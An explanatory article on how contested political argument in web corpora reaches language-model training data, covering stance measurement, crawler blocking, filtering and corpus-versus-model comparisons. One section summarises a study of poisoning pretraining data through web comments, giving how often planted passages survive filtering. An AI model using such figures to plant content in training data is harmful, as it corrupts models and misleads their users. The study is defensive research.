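# How pretraining on contested human argument shapes model stances on disputed claims

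## What is a disputed claim, and when does a model have a stance on it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train them on enormous collections of human writing, much of which is argument, including newspaper columns, forum threads, campaign pages and video comments. The people who wrote it disagree about abortion, taxes, vaccines and the causes of wars. A model trained on their writing might learn to describe these disagreements, or it might lean to one side. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, computer scientists and political scientists have tried to find out which, mostly by asking models to respond to political statements and counting the answers.

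### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the corpus, the text the model will learn from, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers. The procedure doesn't label sentences as true, false or disputed. If one page contains "the death penalty deters murder" and another contains "the death penalty does not deter murder", training adjusts the weights to make each page's wording more probable.

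Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. After "Should abortion be legal?" it may produce a forum-style reply, a second survey question, or the opening of a school essay.

Post-training, the name for all later training, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, often based on which of two answers people preferred. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more next-token training on a chosen set of documents. Researchers favour it because they can change what the model reads without the expense of training a new one.

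A finished chatbot has been through several of these stages, and any of them could have made its answers lean toward one side. Researchers can see the effect of pretraining alone only in the base model.

### Three kinds of dispute

A disputed claim is one that some substantial groups of people publicly assert and others publicly deny, whether or not the evidence settles it.

The dispute over abortion law is mainly about values. Two people can accept the same medical facts about pregnancy and still disagree about whether the state may forbid a woman to end one, and no measurement would resolve their disagreement. A good answer sets out the main positions and the reasons people give for them. An assistant that simply announces that one side is right is making a value judgement that doesn't follow from the facts alone.

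Whether social media harms teenagers' mental health is an open empirical question. It has a correct answer, but researchers still disagree about the size of any effect and about what causes what. A model's answer to such a question can lean one way without being flawed. If the better studies favor one side, the answer should too, with about as much confidence as the studies warrant.

The claim that humans are causing climate change belongs to another category. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, called human influence on warming unequivocal in 2021, yet many people still deny it. A good answer states the finding and may add that some people reject it. Giving the two sides equal standing would be false balance, because it would present a settled claim as open.

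One topic can include all of these. "Humans have warmed the climate" is settled, while "Governments should cut emissions faster" also depends on costs, fairness between countries, and how much one owes to people not yet born. This difference affects how one reads study results. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a large study of how chatbots write about political issues, found that GPT-4o-mini was nearly always neutral or ambivalent about "the ethics of abortion" and consistently favourable to "the reduction of carbon emissions". The study counts both issues as contested in the United States. Readers will see a lean in the favourable emissions texts if they take the prompt as a question about policy, but not if they take it as a question about physics.

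So researchers need to word a claim carefully before they measure a model's stance on it. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, distinguish a stance, which always has a target such as a person, a policy, an event or a claim, from an ideology, which is a stable system of ideas that spans many targets. "Climate change" on its own is a topic, and people can affirm or deny only a proposition about it. The proposition also has to be built carefully. As Chalkidis (2026) points out in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, test prompts that add "is good" to each topic in a list produce "climate change is good", a position hardly anyone holds.

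### Three possible outcomes

If a corpus has 100 passages about a claim, and 70 affirm it while 30 deny it, what might a model learn from them?

A model's answers might convey that people disagree about the claim, who holds which view and, where there is relevant evidence, how strong it is.

A model might adopt the majority view, or the most repeated one, and affirm the claim because affirmations outnumber denials in its training data. These two views can differ, since a press release copied onto 60 websites counts 60 times.

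Or the model might state one side with more confidence than the evidence allows. This outcome overlaps with the previous one if that side is the majority's. But the model could also overstate the minority's side, if something about the minority's pages or something in post-training gave them more weight.

Whether an outcome is a failure depends on the kind of dispute. A model that followed the majority view in a typical corpus would probably be right about the causes of climate change, but it would be wrong if the corpus leaned the other way. To find out whether a model follows the evidence or the majority view, a researcher needs to test it on claims where the two differ, or change the corpus and train again.

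### Putting a number on a stance

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, define a model's stance as its consistency in supporting or opposing a topic or policy. They avoid the word "bias", which readers tend to take as a defect that needs correcting. Consistency matters because a single answer shows little. Decoding, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text, usually involves a random draw, so the same question can get a different answer when asked again.

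The most direct way to measure a stance is to read the model's probabilities rather than sample an answer. Suppose a researcher gives a model the statement "The state should abolish the death penalty", followed by "Agree or disagree?", and the model assigns a probability of 0.56 to "agree" and 0.24 to "disagree", with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.7 and 0.3. The difference, 0.4, is a score on a scale from −1 (certain to disagree) to 1 (certain to agree).

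Companies often keep these probabilities hidden. *Political Plasticity* (2026) estimated them for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano by running each question ten times with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is, at its maximum. These estimates are rough because ten draws are few and a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which pulls the estimates toward an even split. Even exact probabilities cover only the first word of an answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that results from such one-token answers may not carry over to longer text.

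Repeated sampling works on any model. Ask the same question 30 times, and suppose that 21 answers agree and 9 disagree:

score = (21 − 9) / 30 = 0.4

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) provides a demanding check of whether a score like that 0.4 is reliable. It resamples the 30 answers 1,000 times to get a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of agreement, and accepts the result only if the interval contains neither 0.45 nor 0.55. For 21 agreements out of 30, the interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.87. The example narrowly fails because this interval contains 0.55, but 22 agreements would pass.

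Even a model that passes might be reacting to the wording. Suppose it also gives 21 agreements and 9 disagreements to "The state should *not* abolish the death penalty". Agreement now counts against abolition, so the second score is −0.4 and the two scores average zero. The apparent stance came only from the model's tendency to agree with either statement. To test for effects like this, Ceron and colleagues added paraphrases, negations, statements with the opposite meaning, and prompts with the two answer labels in reverse order. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, answered paraphrases about as consistently as six student volunteers did (0.89 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance). It did much worse on negations. Consistent respondents should reverse their answers when a statement is negated, which makes kappa negative. The students' kappa was −0.69,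 and the model's was −0.36.

In their 2025 study of 239 policy statements, Ceron and colleagues combined six versions of each statement with 12 instructions and drew 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging this many answers removes much of the noise, but it helps less with base models. These models best isolate the effect of pretraining, but they are also the hardest to question because they follow instructions poorly. The 2024 team left them out because they gave no reliable answers, and in 2025 the signal was still weak, even with prompts written as text to continue.

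A score also throws information away. Here are four imaginary models, each with 30 answers to the death-penalty statement, this time with room for answers that present both sides:

| Model | Agree | Disagree | Both sides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0.4 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Models C and D both score zero, but their users learn different things. C gives half its users a flat yes and the other half a flat no, so someone who asks only once won't learn that the claim is disputed. D's answers always mention the dispute. Models A and B also share a score, although B's answers never oppose the statement and mostly present both sides. If a researcher discards the both-sides answers as invalid, B's score rises from 0.4 to 1.

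Open-ended answers keep that information. In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues inserted 212 political issues into 3,916 writing requests from real chat logs, such as "write a blog about". A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted each response on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with neutral or ambivalent texts in the middle and refusals in a separate class. The score for an issue is the share of favourable responses minus the share of unfavourable ones. On 500 human-labelled responses, the classifier scored 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.88 once the researchers merged the "only" and "mostly" categories. It almost never labelled a favourable text unfavourable.

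The prompts can still create the stance that the researcher measures. Chalkidis compared fill-in-the-blank prompts with more natural ones written by another model. The fill-in prompts overstated the tested model's lean in the direction of the phrase in the blank, most visibly where the user was supposed to sound neutral. His case study covers two models and six topics, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

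### Why forced choice misleads

For years, researchers usually measured models' stances with a questionnaire, above all the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. There is no neutral option, so a model cannot complete the test and also convey that a proposition is disputed, which is one of the three outcomes.

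Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made the classic case against this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 had used prompts that forced a choice. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models they tested gave no valid answer to any proposition. They then read 100 invalid answers from across their ten models and found that 63 percent argued both sides, while only 6 percent were outright refusals. The forced-choice prompts had therefore made models pick a side when they would often have described the disagreement instead.

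The votes were also unstable. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Small rewordings like this produced contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and on 14 for Mistral 7B. The researchers then had the two models write short opinion pieces, again telling them to take a clear side. On roughly one proposition in three, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format now mostly disagreed. No proposition shifted from disagreement to agreement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format itself made the models more likely to agree.

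Question order can distort results as much. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) discusses a widely reported study that found a Democratic lean in ChatGPT by asking it for its own positions and for those of average Democrats and Republicans. When another critic, Colin Fraser, swapped the order of the two parties, ChatGPT's answers matched the Republican ones most of the time.

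There is a reasonable case for questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that a fixed choice oversimplifies complex beliefs, but defends the test as a consistent basis for large comparisons and cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. The 2024 critique lends some support, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter through all the rewordings. Their exact positions, however, moved by more than the distance the test's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Newer studies have not settled how forcing a choice affects results in general. *GYROval* (2026) lists some in which it seems to exaggerate a model's leanings, some in which it seems to hide them, and one that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

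### The Washington Post's test

In 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent. The figure was 50 percent for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7 percent of its answers and both sides in the other 93 percent.

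These models could answer in their own words, but in no more than 30. Critics argued that this limit has much the same effect as making a model choose from fixed options, because it leaves little room for a second side. One critic reran the test with the Post's instructions and got similar figures. Without those instructions, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell by more than half.

Critics also objected to the choice of questions. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. A model that argues only against conquest is hardly partisan, since most Republicans would argue against it too. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. The test combined disputes about values with questions that have a large factual component in a single percentage, as if the same kind of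 balance were right for both.

These objections do not refute the Post's result. All six models worked under the same conditions, and Gemini fitted both sides into nearly every answer, so the word limit cannot by itself explain why GPT-5.5 did not. Counting sides can also understate a lean, because an answer may mention the opposing case in half a sentence and then side against it. In the critic's rerun, most of GPT-5.5's longer answers still favoured the left to some degree. The best reading is that GPT-5.5 had a real lean on these questions and that the short format made it look far more one-sided than it would in an ordinary conversation.

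Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, has the same worry about slant tests in general. He says slant is hard to gauge without an actual use case. He, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Using human raters avoids having to decide in advance what counts as left or right. But their ratings don't show whether an answer matches the evidence, and a reader who rejects a settled finding may well see slant in an accurate sentence.

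In a 2024 paper, Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to make local claims about models instead of global ones. For example, the Post's test can support the claim that GPT-5.5, when held to 30 words on these questions, gave only left-leaning arguments four times out of five, but not the claim that GPT-5.5 is 80 percent left-wing.

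## How does human argument reach the training data?

Suppose a town is arguing about whether to add fluoride to its drinking water. The local newspaper reports on the council meeting and prints an editorial, and readers argue in the comments. A campaign group posts reasons to vote no, parents swap studies and anecdotes on a forum, and a Wikipedia article describes the wider controversy. All of this is on the web, but developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model, and some of these pages are much more likely to be kept than others. So a corpus with 70 passages for a claim and 30 against it doesn't necessarily reflect a public that is split 70 to 30.

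Companies say little about their training data, so the fullest accounts come from open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for each step of data processing. To build the corpus, Dolma 3, the developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and ended with a pool of 9.7 billion, about 4%. Commercial developers seem to use similar methods. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, also lists text extraction, quality filtering and the removal of duplicates.

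### What the crawler collects

About three quarters of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that dates back to 2008. Its crawler is a program that fetches pages and follows their links to others. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that this does not produce a random sample of the internet. Large crawls favour wikis, news sites, blogs and other platforms where users post, and where people also argue. A small, active minority writes most of that material. Links also affect which pages a crawler fetches first. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) contrasts crawlers that prioritise well-connected pages with a newer design that prioritises pages of high estimated quality. Either kind would probably fetch the Wikipedia article on fluoride before a thread about it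 on a parents' forum.

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the big AI companies' crawlers generally honor these requests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from 3,668 news outlets and matched them with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on political leaning and accuracy. Of the outlets rated neutral, 58.0 percent blocked GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. The gap by accuracy was about as large, with 55.4 percent of high-factuality outlets blocking GPTBot compared with 3.7 percent of low-factuality ones.

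The gap between left and right depends on how one sorts the sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored about 15,200 domains by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. On this measure, 18.5 percent of domains with a mixed audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of strongly Democratic domains and 7.0 percent of strongly Republican ones. So the firmer finding is that sites with mixed audiences block more often than sites on either side. This difference is recent. In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, sites with mixed and one-sided audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler about equally often (2.6 and 3.0 percent).

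Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl that many developers use. The share of tokens from high-factuality outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. Hyperpartisan right-wing content rose from 19.3 to 24.8 percent, and hyperpartisan left-wing content rose from 18.9 to 22.4 percent.

The hyperpartisan figures are probably shares of the text from sites with a known political rating, though the paper doesn't state the base. They can't be shares of all the text in FineWeb, because then nearly half of a general web corpus, which includes recipes, shops and football results, would be hyperpartisan politics. Elsewhere the paper puts hyperpartisan domains at 27.7 percent in 2020 and 31.0 percent in 2025, and its discussion section gives a third set of figures, with much larger increases. All three sets show an increase, but I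 would not rely on any one of them for its size.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not say that blocking caused the change, and two things may reduce the effect of blocking. First, developers can still use old crawls. Olmo 3 drew on 104 Common Crawl snapshots that run to the end of 2024, so it could include years of articles from newspapers that have since blocked crawlers. The missing articles should mostly be about disputes that began after 2023. Second, some developers pay for access. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde are among the papers that allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block others. OpenAI's corpus may therefore include much mainstream reporting that FineWeb lacks.

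### Rules, languages and copies

A saved web page is full of menus, cookie notices and code, so extraction software pulls out what looks like the main text. This is the first step that can remove a comment thread. If the comments are kept, they follow the article in the same document. Later filters accept or reject the whole page, so whether a comment is kept depends heavily on the article above it.

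The next stage filters pages with simple rules. *Olmo 3* describes software that drops pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A language classifier then discards everything that isn't in English, including French or Polish arguments about fluoride, however good they are. Together these steps removed 84.6 percent of the documents.

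The filtering rules don't test for opinion, but they can still remove some kinds of writing more than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each of three categories of technical text that the model's developers had chosen for training. A forum thread full of one-line replies and repeated quotations probably faces a similar risk of removal, while an editorial in full paragraphs faces little. Lists of banned words, which the makers of the older C4 corpus used, are also likely to remove heated arguments more often than calm ones. Ziems and colleagues note that C4 ended up with a lot of Wikipedia articles, patents and American news.

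Deduplication, the removal of copies, matters for disputes because it determines how many times a press release posted on 60 websites appears in the training data. Olmo 3's developers first deleted exact copies, which cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. They then looked for near-copies, such as the same article under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within documents, keeping at least one copy of each.

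After deduplication, the press release counts about once. But if 60 people each write their own comment against fluoride, all 60 comments remain, because the software compares wording, not positions. Deduplication therefore weakens copy-and-paste campaigns but largely preserves how common an opinion is among individual writers.

Olmo 3's developers later put some repetition back. They scored the remaining pages for quality, discarded the worst and included the best up to seven times. A page can therefore appear seven times in the final corpus because a classifier scored it highly, regardless of how often people copied it.

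### What quality classifiers reward

A quality classifier is a small model that gives each page a score. Its developers train it on examples of text they consider good, so its scores depend on their choice of examples. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two popular classifiers change the mixture. They sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats and checked the formats of the highest-scoring pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is trained to predict a larger model's ratings of educational value. The one from DCLM, another open data project, gives high scores to text that resembles chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

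| Format | Share before (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Editorials, essays and other long nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Press releases and organisations' news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
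| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

Both classifiers roughly double the share of editorials and essays and cut the share of news reports. In the fluoride dispute, the newspaper's editorial would be more likely to be kept than its report of the meeting. The classifiers differ on forums, with the DCLM selection holding nearly three times as much comment and forum text as the FineWeb-Edu selection from the same crawl. Debate websites have no row because the scheme has no separate category for them, but most would presumably count as forums of one kind or the other.

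The campaign group's page is relatively likely to be filtered out. *AboutMe* (2024), an earlier study of about ten filters, found that nearly all of them removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even on the same topic.

The same study found that classifiers trained to favour pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave news sites high scores, the opposite of what Wettig and colleagues found. Whether news reports are kept therefore depends on which examples developers use to train the classifier.

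Tone affects a page's score independently of its content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia substantially raised average scores in all 26 subject areas tested. A parent's angry post about fluoride and a detached summary of the same claims can therefore get very different scores. This favors encyclopedia articles about a dispute over writing by the people involved in it.

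Developers choose filters largely by how well the resulting models do on standard tests, and training on some kinds of argument raises scores more than training on others. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on each of a dozen types of web text. The model trained on opinion ranked fourth, and those trained on discussion forums or news did noticeably worse. The English source corpus held roughly 416 billion tokens of opinion, 404 billion of news and 314 billion of forum discussion, so a shortage of text does not explain the gap. But "opinion" here includes product reviews and sermons as well as political columns.

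### How many comments get through?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often comments make it all the way. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short test passages and ran the copies through Dolma 3's filters. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the passages. Of the pages that remained at each stage, 28.8 percent passed the rules, 40.4 percent passed the language filters and 47.1 percent passed the quality classifier. The three filters together let through 5.5 percent:

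0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

The whole chain is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

About 6,180 of the 181,857 pages had comments. Roughly 4,450 still had them after extraction, 1,280 after the rules, 520 after the language filters, and 240 at the end. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, 7.2 percent of the time, which would raise the final share to about 0.18 percent of all pages.

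Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 percent for comments with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show that comments are about twice as common. The 0.13 percent is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach any corpus, while Wikipedia's 0.067 percent is a share of the pool left after the rules, the language filter and deduplication.

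A rough correction makes the gap much wider. Without the quality classifier, which Olmo 3's developers applied only after they had built the pool, about 0.28 percent of crawled pages pass the filters with their comments intact. Olmo 3's rules and language filter kept 15.4 percent of all pages, so pages with comments would make up about 1.8 percent of those kept (0.28 divided by 15.4), some 27 times Wikipedia's share. This assumes that the two crawls are similar and that deduplication removes comment pages at the same rate as others. It also counts documents rather than the amount of text, and many of these pages will have only a few lines of comment under a long article.

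The estimate covers only part of the argument on the web. Most of the comments that Graf and colleagues detected were on WordPress sites, typically blogs and small publications, and very few were on sites that run forum software. Wettig and colleagues' 8.3 percent is the share of tokens on pages that consist mainly of comments or forum posts, so a news story with a thread underneath would usually count as news.

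Models rewrite some forum text before it enters the training data. In a shorter second stage of training, 5.9 percent of Olmo 3's tokens came from Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions. The developers used only forums on academic subjects, but a multiple-choice question normally has one right answer, so a thread in which people disagreed may lose that disagreement. Paraphrase can also hide where a claim came from by making a stranger's comment read like an encyclopedia entry. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite pages in Wikipedia-like English, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of 300 documents.

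### Do the filters favour a viewpoint?

The filters used to select training data may favour some sides of an argument over others. Ziems and colleagues cite work in which classifiers trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Educated, urban Americans tend to vote Democratic, so a filter that favours their prose could tilt a corpus to the left without testing for political content. Filters for toxic language show racial and dialect bias, so they may remove some groups' side of an argument more often.

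Ceron and colleagues studied the political content of training data directly and conclude that differences in curation may have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics. They compared Dolma 3 with two older corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile, whose makers had selected text in different ways, and found very similar stances on eight policy issues in all three. The data for Olmo 3's second stage, which went through stricter selection, shows a similar pattern. About 4.9 percent of its sampled documents had a clear political lean, down from 6.0 percent in the main corpus, while the ratio of left to right hardly changed.

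This comparison would miss any bias that all the filters share, because all these corpora had already been through some selection. It could also miss a filter that removes one side of a single dispute, such as fluoride, without changing the totals for broad policy areas. A cleaner test would be to label the stance of every page in one crawl, apply one filter, and count the stances again. Wettig and colleagues did this for format and topic and found large shifts. On present evidence, filters change the amount and tone of argument in the training data far more than they change the balance between sides.

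## Which way does the training data lean, and do models follow it?

Two groups of researchers have measured the political balance of training data and checked whether models' answers lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues labelled samples from six datasets and compared them with models' positions in eight policy areas. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for 32 US Supreme Court rulings and also compares models' views with those of the American public. Both groups found that models' positions resemble those in their training data. The evidence for this is fairly good, though weaker than the correlations first suggest, and neither study can show that the data caused the resemblance.

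### Left, right and neutral documents

The first version of Ceron and colleagues' paper, from September 2025, was mainly about OLMo 2. The current version covers its successor, Olmo 3, and two older open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which were trained on RefinedWeb and the Pile respectively. Four of the six datasets are Olmo 3's. Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 are for pretraining, with Dolmino 3 providing more selective text for the second stage. The other two are for post-training, one with example answers and one with paired answers that show which is better.

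Labeling billions of documents is impractical, so the researchers drew a random sample of 200,000 documents from each of two datasets, RefinedWeb and the Pile. Their program reads through a dataset and keeps the first 200,000 documents. After that, the k-th document has a 200,000/k chance of replacing one of those already kept, so the millionth has a one in five chance. This gives every document the same chance of ending up in the sample. Samples of this size are large enough, since doubling an early sample of OLMo 2's data from 100,000 to 200,000 documents moved the left-leaning share only from 4.1 to 4.3 percent.

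Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. Most neutral documents had nothing to do with politics, and the largest groups were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic problems.

In Dolma 3, 3.84 percent of documents leaned left and 2.17 percent leaned right, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. All six datasets had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, with ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. Political documents are a small share of the data, but Dolma 3's full pool of 9.7 billion documents would contain more than 500 million of them if the same rate held throughout.

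The post-training data is more lopsided, but a smaller share of it is political. About 5.8 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining documents had a political lean, compared with 1.6 percent of the example answers and 2.1 percent of the paired answers. The post-training data could still matter, because a few thousand left-leaning answers in the format the assistant will later use might affect its behaviour more than the same number of blog posts.

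Labelling errors may account for some of the measured lean to the left. The paper's first version used a different labeller, Llama 3.1 70B, and tested it on 4,434 articles from 94 American news outlets that human experts had labelled. Llama seldom confused the two sides, labelling 5.6 percent of right-leaning articles left and 1.4 percent of left-leaning articles right. It mislabelled neutral articles more often, 14.1 percent as left and 5.5 percent as right, which is 2.6 false lefts for every false right. Llama then found the same ratio of left to right in the Pile.

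So mislabelled neutral documents could account for part of the skew in those first results. It is unclear how much, because recipes and computer code are harder to mistake for politics than neutral news stories are. If Llama had mislabelled recipes and code as often as it mislabelled news, it would have labelled about a fifth of the Pile political, but it labelled only 5.4 percent. The two-model rule in the current version should miss fewer political documents than either model would alone, but it also includes neutral documents that either model mislabels as political.

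Ceron and colleagues also measured the lean without a classifier. They counted the documents from each of the 94 news outlets and used the human labels to decide which way each outlet leans. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of these documents in the three datasets they could check this way.

This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, about 79 percent would have come from the left. The first version of the paper corrected for this by giving more weight to documents from the scarcer right-leaning outlets, which lowered the left's share to between 59 and 65 percent. The matched documents are also only about 1 percent of a sample, and none of them are blogs. The check therefore supports a moderate left lean in the news portion of the corpora but provides little evidence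 about the rest.

### What each side writes about

In OLMo 2's main corpus, right-leaning text comes more from blogs and less from established news outlets than left-leaning text does. Blogs among the corpus's 25 largest sources of political text supplied 17 percent of all right-leaning documents and 12 percent of left-leaning ones, while news outlets among those sources supplied 7 percent and 11 percent. The biggest left-leaning sources were The Guardian and HuffPost, and the biggest right-leaning ones included the forum FreeRepublic and the opinion site Townhall. The gap in news outlets was wider in the more selective second-stage data, where they supplied 14 percent of left-leaning documents and 1 percent of right-leaning ones.

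Left-leaning and right-leaning text mostly covers the same topics. In Dolma 3, the two shared 16 of their 20 largest topics, including climate change, schools, guns, Israel and American elections. Race, gender and gay rights were in the top 20 only on the left, while Christianity, markets and prices, tax fights in Congress and net neutrality were there only on the right.

Even on the same topic, left- and right-leaning documents often don't contradict each other directly. In GPT-5's summaries of the arguments for the paper's first version, right-leaning documents on climate stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and the dangers of rapid regulation, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority. The former are largely about the harm a policy would do, and the latter about why it is needed. A corpus like this contains far fewer direct contradictions ("X is true"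 versus "X is false") than the number of left and right documents might suggest.

Support for climate action counts as left in this scheme, so an article that accurately reports the causes of warming and then calls for lower emissions adds to the left's total. A corpus balanced on this measure would not necessarily be more accurate.

### Scoring a corpus and a model on the same issues

To compare documents with models, Ceron and colleagues needed a common scale. They chose eight broad policies and had a language model decide whether each political document supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The corpus's stance is then

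score = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the Pile sample, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it:

(1,061 − 313) / (1,061 + 313) = 748 / 1,374 ≈ 0.54

The same calculation on the published counts gives these scores for the Pile and RefinedWeb:

| Policy | Left's usual position | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
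|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Support | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | Support | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | Support | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Oppose | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | Oppose | −0.47 | −0.41 |
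| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | Oppose | −0.47 | −0.49 |

Both corpora lean left on all eight issues, but the strength of the lean varies a great deal. On migration, the documents are almost evenly split, with 459 in the Pile favoring tighter limits and 533 opposing them.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports a different result on economics. It had language models, prompted to take on various personas, label documents on 15 topics in C4, the older corpus filtered with lists of banned words. It found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, gay rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics, where the Pile and RefinedWeb have some of their largest scores. C4 may differ from those corpora, or the two labelling methods may separate left from right at different points. Ceron and colleagues gave their labeller the definition "Free markets, deregulation,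 privatization", a package that many economic moderates would reject.

The formula leaves out neutral documents, including any that give both sides equal weight. An encyclopedia article that sets out the arguments for and against a carbon tax therefore adds nothing to the score, although it may be the kind of document that best teaches a model that the tax is disputed.

The stance labels are better than the left-right labels in the first version, though far from perfect. The researchers tested two models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 documents that people had labelled. Precision, the share of a model's labels that are right, averaged 0.77 for Qwen and 0.78 for GPT. Recall, the share of the documents in each class that the model finds, averaged 0.88 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT. Both models had their lowest precision, 0.69, on law and order. Some policies had few test documents, with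 only 11 supporting and 15 opposing in one case.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used their questionnaire of 239 policy statements and collected 2,160 answers to each. The statements come from voting advice websites in seven European countries, which help people find the party closest to their views. Each statement counts for or against one or more of the eight policies. For instance, agreeing that childcare should be free three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state.

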